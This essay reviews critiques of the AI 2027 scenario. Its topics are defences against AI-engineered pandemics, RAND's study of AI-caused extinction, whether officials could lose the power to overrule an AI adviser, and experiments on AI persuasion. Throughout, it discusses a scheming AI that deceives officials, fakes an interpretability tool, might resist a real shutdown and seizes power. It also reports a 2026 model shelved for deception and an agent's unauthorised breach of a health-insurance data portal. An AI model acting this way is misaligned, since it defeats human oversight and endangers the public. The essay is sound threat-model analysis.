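Buterin first objects that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defences roughly where they were. According to the scenario's charts, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and people can upload their minds to computers. Yet in mid-2030 the AI's engineered diseases still kill most people within hours.

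Buterin lists several defences that were already under development in 2025. Better ventilation, air filters and UVC (a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs) could cut airborne transmission to a quarter. With passive tests, people could learn within hours that they were infected, and if they then stayed at home, transmission might fall to a third of what remained. Even a crude boost to the immune system of the airways could divide it by another 1.5. Together, these measures could reduce transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), within his estimate of a 10- to 20-fold reduction.

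He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Without immunity or precautions, one person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others. An outbreak shrinks when that number falls below 1. An 18-fold reduction brings it to between 0.67 and 1, so the claim just about holds. A 10-fold reduction leaves it at 1.2 or more, and measles keeps spreading. The calculation also assumes that the three measures don't overlap, and an engineered disease could be more contagious than measles or not spread through the air at all.

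The diseases in *AI 2027* are hard to notice because they cause no symptoms at first. Ordinary PCR tests wouldn't find them either, since PCR copies only genetic sequences that testers already know to look for. Buterin proposes continuously sequencing genetic material in the environment, which could reveal a new virus before anyone felt ill.

He grants that much of this would be unrealistic on a short schedule in today's world. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He doesn't claim that humans would win easily, and his defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), though he thinks neither would give the AI such a sudden and complete victory. A good chance of partial failure might be enough to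 deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

Deterrence fits Agent-5's behavior in *AI 2027*, where it puts off a coup because the attempt might fail. But deterrence only delays the coup, and an AI that can wait will look for a way around the filters or for a time when people have stopped maintaining them.

Buterin makes a similar argument about computer security. In the short term, an attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find a lot of bugs. If everyone has one, developers can find and fix the bugs before releasing the software. He points to a long decline in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, though his trend line comes from a survey compiled by a chatbot. Some bugs would remain, because people's intentions are complicated and companies will always cut corners on unimportant programs. He thinks neither problem should affect the systems that keep people alive.

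He knows this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. But *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that if even they couldn't produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes.

### If the AI already runs the defences

Buterin says three conditions must hold for the defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and they can't all be puppets of Consensus-1, the joint successor that the American and Chinese AIs build in the race ending. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defences at once. Finally, it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. To guard against this last danger, he proposes personal AI advisers loyal to their users.

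These conditions have failed by mid-2030 in the race ending. Consensus-1 has replaced both leading AIs, so no independent second-strongest AI can install the lamps, and the media are captured. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour investing in defence. In its reply to them, the AI Futures Project argued more generally that there is no defence if the attacker's and defender's AIs are both misaligned, though defence might be possible if only some of the AIs were.

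A few of Buterin's measures would still partly work. An air filter works whoever governs the country, as long as someone keeps it running. A testing network is much more fragile, because an AI that controls the software can falsely report that all is well. Without the testing, the 18-fold reduction becomes 6-fold, and a disease as contagious as measles would again spread. If people also hesitated to take an immune booster designed by Consensus-1, as they might, only the fourfold reduction from cleaner air would be left.

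Buterin's argument therefore changes little about the last chapter of the race ending, but it seriously challenges the earlier chapters. In 2027 and 2028 other companies still have their own models, and cities and countries could still choose to run their own defences. He thinks policy can change how far the leading AI is ahead of everyone else, so he wants advanced AI to be widely available and thinks a race to beat China makes things more dangerous. For the same reason, he would rather make people harder to hurt than build a central surveillance system, which a powerful AI could take over. He still supports alignment research and slowing the development of superintelligence.

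Buterin's argument fits rather badly with the one about slow diffusion. If hospitals take decades to adopt a better algorithm, building owners won't all install germ-killing lamps within three years. He can reply that *AI 2027* has to be consistent, and that a world too slow to install the lamps is also too slow to build a million robots a month. That's fair, but the AI has to build only what its attack requires, in zones where governments have waived the rules, while the defenders need the cooperation of almost everyone who owns a building.

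### RAND on whether an AI could kill everyone

A study at the research organisation RAND examined only the final step, whether an AI could kill everyone, and not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

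Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out to target directly. Explosions over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

Disease is a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI sends drones after the survivors.

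Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The AI would have to arrange this without international monitors stopping it.

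Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to intend it, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going without humans. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, also acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine several methods. The hypothesis therefore held up only in part. The team thinks extinction would be very hard to bring about, but it found ways it could happen.

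*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND's study used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that had won control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

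The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the Netherlands and could occupy it. An AI that wanted to take over by force would need something similar. Still, the reply is right that RAND's result is about the killing, not the takeover. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has the robots, the factories and the cooperation of both governments before it attacks, so it meets most of RAND's requirements. The study is more relevant to Sable, which releases its disease before it has an industrial base to rely on.

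### Reviews of the story as a whole

Gary Marcus complained that both the Sable story and *AI 2027* need too many unlikely events. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he supposed that *AI 2027* needs eight independent events and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. The chance of all eight is then 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion. This result depends heavily on the 5% estimate, since a 50% chance for each event would make it about 0.4%, which is 100 million times as high.

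Marcus also thought that *AI 2027* never explains how each new agent becomes so much better than the last. It mentions synthetic training data, for instance, which works well in mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to check synthetic data about the effects of a tariff or a war. In Marcus's view, the scenario relies on vivid writing where it should give evidence, and it may help AI companies raise money and speed up the race.

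His doubts about the early technical steps look weaker now that AI is measurably speeding up AI research. But his distinction between mathematics and messier subjects is close to the gap that Kapoor and colleagues still reported in November 2026, and an AI adviser would work mostly on the messier subjects.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, criticised the scenario from the opposite direction. He agreed that AI would probably kill or effectively replace humanity, and called the race ending the only realistic one of the two. But he found the story too smooth, with no wars, scandals or strange laws to interrupt it. He also thought it was "very wrong" to give one company a lead of three months or more, because researchers change employers, talk at parties and publish results. He doubted that the AI would need so many humanoid robots, or a bioweapon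 at the end, because it could keep people as something like pets or kill them with ordinary machines.

In its review, Inference Magazine doubted that automated programmers would speed up research as much as the scenario claims. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has 200,000 of them and the equivalent of 5 million Nvidia H100 chips for experiments, or 25 per programmer. Labs already have more ideas than they can test, so the magazine expected the programmers to speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, instead of 5. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is within the magazine's range. That estimate doesn't settle the disagreement, because the scenario's factor of 5 is for AI programmers better than any human.

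The review was harsher about the politics. It found it extremely unrealistic that the Oversight Committee would be delighted at the chance to beat China, since great powers usually fear anything that might upset nuclear deterrence, even the impression that one of them is about to gain a decisive advantage. It also objected that every country except the United States and China has only a minor role. The criticism of the committee gets some support from Kokotajlo's tabletop exercises, in which players usually wanted a deal.

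The reviewer found the bad ending less frightening because it depends on leaders acting irresponsibly, and would have worried more if things had gone wrong even though everyone behaved defensibly. But the reviewer doesn't say what a responsible leader would do. The reviewer sees reasonable objections to a pause, global governance and national regulation, and concedes that responsible and irresponsible decisions can look quite similar from a distance.

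## Would governments let an AI adviser decide?

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 starts advising senior officials in December 2027, and by the middle of 2028 it more or less governs through them. The scenario presents this as one continuous change, but using an AI, relying on it and being unable to overrule it are different situations. There is now plenty of evidence that officials use AI and some that they might come to rely on it, but this evidence doesn't show that they would lose the power to overrule it.

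### From using an AI to being unable to overrule it

An official who merely uses an AI could do the same work without it, but more slowly. The visible signs of this use would be contracts, licences and log-ins. If the service went down for a week, the ministry would fall behind but make much the same decisions.

An official who relies on an AI can no longer do the job properly without it. In *AI 2027*, the prospect of losing access to Agent-5 feels as disabling as having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by your best friend. An outsider might notice this reliance if an outage stops decisions or the ministry stops hiring human analysts. Officials would also reject very few recommendations, but that alone proves little, because sensible people would nearly always accept the advice of an honest adviser who was nearly always right. A more informative test would be to add deliberate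 mistakes to the advice and count how many the officials catch.

Officials have lost the power to overrule an AI when an order to ignore it or switch it off would fail. The order could fail because the AI blocks it, because nobody else can do the AI's work, or because the people who must carry it out ask the AI first. Until somebody gives the order, this loss of power looks like reliance. A government could hold regular drills in which it works without the system for a day, but a scheming AI might cooperate with a drill and resist only a real shutdown.

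Before Agent-4 arrives in the story, government officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency system to shut down any data centre where they detect something suspicious. A small group also plans for an AI going rogue, but the intelligence agencies mostly worry that it would escape and ally with a foreign adversary. They don't seem to have a plan for an AI that stays where it is and gives good advice.

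### Would politicians recognise the threat?

L Rudolf L, who wrote *A History of the Future*, doubts that AI companies could push the American government aside. In reply to a reader, Rudolf argued that politicians have plenty of faults but usually notice serious threats to their power. Rudolf added that there is only one government but several competing labs. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic in 2026 fit this view, since officials were reacting to a supplier's limits on how they could use its models.

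The reader expected the government to react too slowly, acting only once a company could credibly automate everyone's job. By then, the company might also be able to build an automated army.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on speed, is that Rudolf was talking about companies. A company that defies the government looks like a rival to officials, while a useful adviser looks like an advantage over their rivals. *AI 2027* points out that officials have the opposition party, the voters, unemployment and China to worry about besides whether to trust Agent-5. Giving it up would make all of these harder to deal with, while the danger from Agent-5 would seem remote and hard to prove.

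This explains a single official's behaviour better than a whole government's. Governments employ auditors and counterintelligence officers partly to scrutinise people who seem helpful, and a minister whose enemies all consult the same adviser has good reason to wonder whose side it is on. As Rudolf's point about competing labs suggests, a suspicious official could also ask another company's AI for a second opinion. In *AI 2027* that would be of limited use, because no American competitor has an AI close to Agent-5.

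### How often people follow bad advice

For *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school gave people puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. When people consulted the chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI if it was right, and 15 points lower if it was wrong. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong.

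Futurism's *Just Giving Up* describes one of three experiments, in which 359 people took part. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

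Deferring this much can be reasonable. If the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 stayed the same however often the chatbot was right, consulting it would help on average whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (where 25p = 15(1 − p)). Agent-5 would be right far more often than that. It would deliberately mislead people only about a few subjects, mostly its own power, so its overall record would look excellent.

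People can get better at rejecting faulty AI advice when they have a reason to be accurate and quickly learn whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which half of 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback. With these incentives and feedback, the rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. Officials have much more than 20 cents at stake, but they seldom get quick feedback. A president who follows bad advice about China, for example, may not find out that it was bad for years.

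Military training might help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a picture whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

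Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That mistake can also be deadly. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

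Differences in design probably explain part of the gap between these results and Shaw and Nave's. In the aircraft experiment, people committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and they could check the advice against the picture. The percentages exclude the harder rounds, where nobody could check. An official who asks Agent-5 for a China strategy may not already have one, and has no picture to check the advice against.

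The cadets' good judgement also depended on honest information about testing. They cared little whether advice came from a person or an AI, but they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the source as extensively tested, against 4.6% otherwise. It is right to give tested advice more weight, provided the test reports are true. In the story, Agent-5 produces a fake interpretability tool that performs perfectly in every test. A long record of accuracy could make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people follow a machine's mistakes more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

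### Partial influence adds up

Many government decisions are about how much to spend or how far to go, so an official can move part of the way towards the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean workers chose a pension portfolio, saw either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI, then revised their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about a municipal task with advice from two AIs and gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

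People in both experiments kept some independence, but they didn't hear from the same adviser every day. Suppose an official moves 37% of the remaining distance towards the AI's position at each meeting and gets no other advice in between. After five meetings the official has moved 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90%, of the way. The pension experiment gave advice only once, about a hypothetical choice, so it didn't test whether people would keep moving. Other advisers would normally pull the official back, unless they had all been talking to the same AI.

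Today's chatbots tend to agree with people, which may limit their influence. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had 1,500 participants make 30 kinds of decision, including investments and support for public policies. In all 30, the standard model was more agreeable than disagreeable and more flattering than critical, and it framed its advice to suit what participants were already inclined to do. Such an adviser might become very popular with ministers but change little of what they do.

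An AI could overcome people's reluctance to defer to it by telling them what they are already inclined to believe. In experiments with predictions of teachers' performance, people did not generally follow an algorithm against other evidence, but they were more willing to accept a low prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Similarly, Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons would reach generals who already expect the worst of China.

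AI advice may also make it harder to admit uncertainty. Participants in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) could decline to answer a question, but AI advice made them less willing to do so, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This seems relevant to the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which voted on Agent-4 when nobody knew whether the model was safe.

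Experiments with working officials are rarer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a randomised trial with the Colorado staff who decide unemployment benefit claims. An AI suggested questions for claimants and employers, which the staff could edit or delete. A control group working on the same kind of cases without AI did just as well and just as fast, even though the staff rated the AI highly and it seemed to be a big improvement when compared with old case records.

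The trial shows that officials can like a system that isn't helping them, though it didn't measure whether they accepted bad advice. An agency that only asked its staff, or only compared results with the past, would probably have adopted the system. Magesh and colleagues also found that the AI might make officials' work more consistent. That is good for claimants, whose outcomes shouldn't depend on who handles their case, but it also means that a mistake in the AI could affect everyone in the same way.

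### What officials do in exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that simulates an AI crisis and was first run in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former US government principals or staff and the rest analysts. They played the president's most senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

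The meeting opens after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The players spent much of their time trying to work out who was to blame, because the best responses to China and to a rogue AI were incompatible. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and might require moves to pre-empt China in the Taiwan Strait, while a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Once they knew an AI was responsible, players in every run wanted to attack it, with suggestions ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the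 government could do so without help from the manufacturers.

This gives Rudolf some support, since nobody in the exercise seems to have had trouble seeing a rogue AI as an enemy once it had killed people. But Agent-5 doesn't attack anyone at this stage of *AI 2027*. More worryingly, the exercise suggests that governments would depend on outside expertise and AI in a crisis. The players needed someone to tell them quickly who was responsible, and they noted that most AI expertise is in private companies. In every run, at least some of them wanted AI-enabled defences. A government in that position might well ask its most capable AI who had attacked, and Agent-5 could blame China.

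RAND has run many more of these exercises. Rich Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios over about a year. A set held in Europe comes closer to the problem of a trusted AI system. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty at a time, played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT to carry out cyberattacks. Its developer had public money and the government's public support.

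Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the company chose to tell them. They spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. They had these problems even though no AI was trying to deceive them. However, they noticed their dependence and asked for independent technical experts, which the officials in *AI 2027* could have done before Agent-5 arrived.

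### What governments already let AI do

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* cites a study by the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT in which ministers used chatbots to structure their ideas and organise information. Such use is hard to measure from outside. One digital minister's ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he didn't use chatbots at all as minister.

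A minister who asks a chatbot to organise some notes is using it, in the sense above, and could easily stop. The armed forces are closer to depending on AI. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which helps American commanders identify targets. With it, twenty people in one army corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used the system to give senior commanders information in minutes that once took hours or days. The commanders still decide, but if Maven failed or gave bad results, an army that had kept only the twenty people couldn't quickly go back to the old method.

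Reliance on AI can also come from rules rather than individual trust. Early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to find suspected combatants, suggested that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had decided to accept. They warn that procedures could require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. Training every operator to be sceptical would not necessarily prevent this.

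Civilian agencies have made similar mistakes with much simpler software that had no ability to persuade them. In 2013 Michigan began using a model to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It led to false accusations against more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000, according to Magesh and colleagues.

Utah is loosening human oversight of a prescribing AI in planned stages. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

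This seems reasonable for acne cream. If physicians found no errors in 500 independent cases, they could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 0.6%. That calculation assumes later cases resemble earlier ones, which wouldn't hold for an AI like Agent-5. Utah's pilot supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions will demand a good record before they give AI more responsibility. It also shows that institutions may schedule a reduction in oversight before the AI has that record.

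### Two warnings in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Rudolf would have predicted that reaction. Politicians recognised an intrusion and took it seriously even though it did little harm. But the agent had broken in from outside, and nobody in the government relied on it as an adviser. The delay of about three months is more troubling, because the government couldn't respond until it knew about the intrusion.

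OpenAI itself acted on a warning that autumn when it shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

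The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* votes 6–4 to carry on after a warning that sounds rather similar. OpenAI's decision is some evidence against the story, because a leading company in a fierce race held back a model over how it behaved. OpenAI might have found it harder to stop using the model internally. Cancelling a release loses a company sales and some prestige, whereas shelving Agent-4 would have deprived OpenBrain of most of its research capacity while a Chinese competitor was two months behind.

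The pause was also short, ending when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but the newer model could be better aligned or, like the retrained Agent-4, only better at passing tests. No government committee voted on OpenAI's decision, so it is better evidence of how companies behave than of how officials would.

### Could the United States pause?

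In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied, "I don't know. That's a good question." He worried that China might not pause, and that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

One critic of *AI 2027* concluded that it had taught Vice President Vance to fear China more than AI. Another reader thought it was a very good sign that he hadn't dismissed a pause outright. Both are reasonable readings of his short answer. Vance worried that China wouldn't pause too, and the committee in the story votes to continue for the same reason. There would be much less reason to worry if each country could verify that the other had stopped.

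The two governments have since begun to talk, which the President in the race ending refuses to do. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted something like that channel. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

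US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if both countries followed such a rule, it might not prevent much of what happens in *AI 2027*, where officials still have to approve high-level decisions but almost never refuse. A stronger rule would require that officials be able to check the advice without asking the same AI, and have enough people and equipment to carry on if they reject the advice.

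## Could an AI talk its way to power?

Superpersuasion is the ability to change people's minds far better than the best human persuaders can. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose to leave it out of *AI 2027*. They weren't sure that even a superintelligence could get a typical person to betray their country through text alone, though they didn't rule it out. Agent-5 uses ordinary office politics and lobbying instead. It is much better at these than any human, but the team thinks the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist.

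Many objections to AI persuasion therefore don't apply to this scenario, because Agent-5 has advantages as a lobbyist that no human has. It gives officials the best advice they can get on everything else, and the Oversight Committee already believes that it is probably safe. It also runs as 400,000 copies with a shared memory, or about 750 for each member of Congress. With these advantages, it could succeed even if AI can't override a senator's judgment through conversation, and even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

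The later chapters of the scenario go somewhat beyond this modest claim. The few people who warn about Agent-5 in December 2027 have only weak evidence, so others could dismiss them without unusual persuasion. But by mid-2028 even suspicious people often "mellow out" after long conversations with Agent-5, and by 2030 the AI has complete control of government and the media. Ordinary lobbyists for even very rich industries don't achieve this, because they face hostile journalists and opposing lobbyists.

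Money might partly explain how the media lose their independence, since early investors in the special economic zones become trillionaires and could buy many newspapers, but the scenario never describes how it happens. The lobbyist claim is enough for the steps up to December 2027, when humans probably lose their last chance of control. If journalists and doubters stayed independent in 2028, though, that date might be too early.

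### How far one conversation moves people

In late summer 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of that shift remained a month later. The chats lasted roughly six minutes and had little effect on people who already agreed with the AI, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

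David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so they may have been more careful than usual. The shift was much larger, at least ten points, when the team asked people in Massachusetts about a less familiar question, legalising psychedelic drugs.

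Opinions about candidates aren't right or wrong, so that experiment can't show whether an AI can talk people into mistakes. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz with 1,242 participants. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The researchers assigned each persuader an answer to promote, which was sometimes wrong, and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose it. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did.

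People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. This fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, about twice as large a drop. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when it promoted wrong answers. But the humans in this experiment were ordinary online recruits, and an official's human advisers are usually more persuasive than that.

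*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, usually for about 14 minutes. AI moved their agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points.

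In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect larger than the AI's average. Among people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Together with the quiz, this is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people gave up money they could have kept. But the amounts were very small, and giving to a children's charity barely goes against most people's interests.

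### More claims, not cleverer tricks

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*, is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. They also compared the effects of model size, training, personal information and style of argument.

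Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

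Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. This is surprising if you expect a manipulative AI to work by finding each person's weakness. Telling the AI to use a lot of facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

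The claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims in the 2025 study as accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would produce a persuasive effect of about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

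False claims don't seem to be the reason for the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became neither more persuasive nor significantly less so. In the 2026 experiments, people could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. An AI could therefore be careless with the truth and lose little persuasive power, at least until someone checked its claims.

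The 2026 experiments also give the best evidence that quantity matters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. These debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but they improved by one point, which could easily have been chance. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

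In *AI 2027*, officials talk to Agent-5 through a video avatar. The avatar can't speak much faster than a human aide if people are to follow it, so the persuasive advantage that researchers have measured might mostly disappear. Agent-5 could still send long documents, and it is far more capable than the models in these experiments. But even if it were only as persuasive as today's AI at human speed, it would be about as good as a championship debater, which is supposedly more than the plot needs.

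### From strangers to a cabinet

The people in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers talking to a stranger about something they didn't have to decide. Agent-5 has to influence a few powerful people for months, while their staff read the same papers and their rivals look for mistakes. Knowing about the issue gives people some protection, but not much. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about it and 5.4 among those who knew more.

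The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. A single conversation with Agent-5 in December 2027 would probably matter very little by the following autumn.

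But officials in the story talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. Suppose each conversation moves someone 12 points and 40% of any shift remains after a month, about what the 2025 study found for GPT-4o. With one conversation a month, the total shift just after each one approaches 12 / (1 − 0.4), or 20 points. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it approaches almost 60. The second figure is surely too high, since opinions can move only so far and the AI runs out of new arguments. Nobody has measured how quickly these limits reduce the effect of each new conversation.

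An AI can also become less persuasive with repetition. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly a point with each question. The decline came mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude promoted the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues found no such drop for human persuaders.

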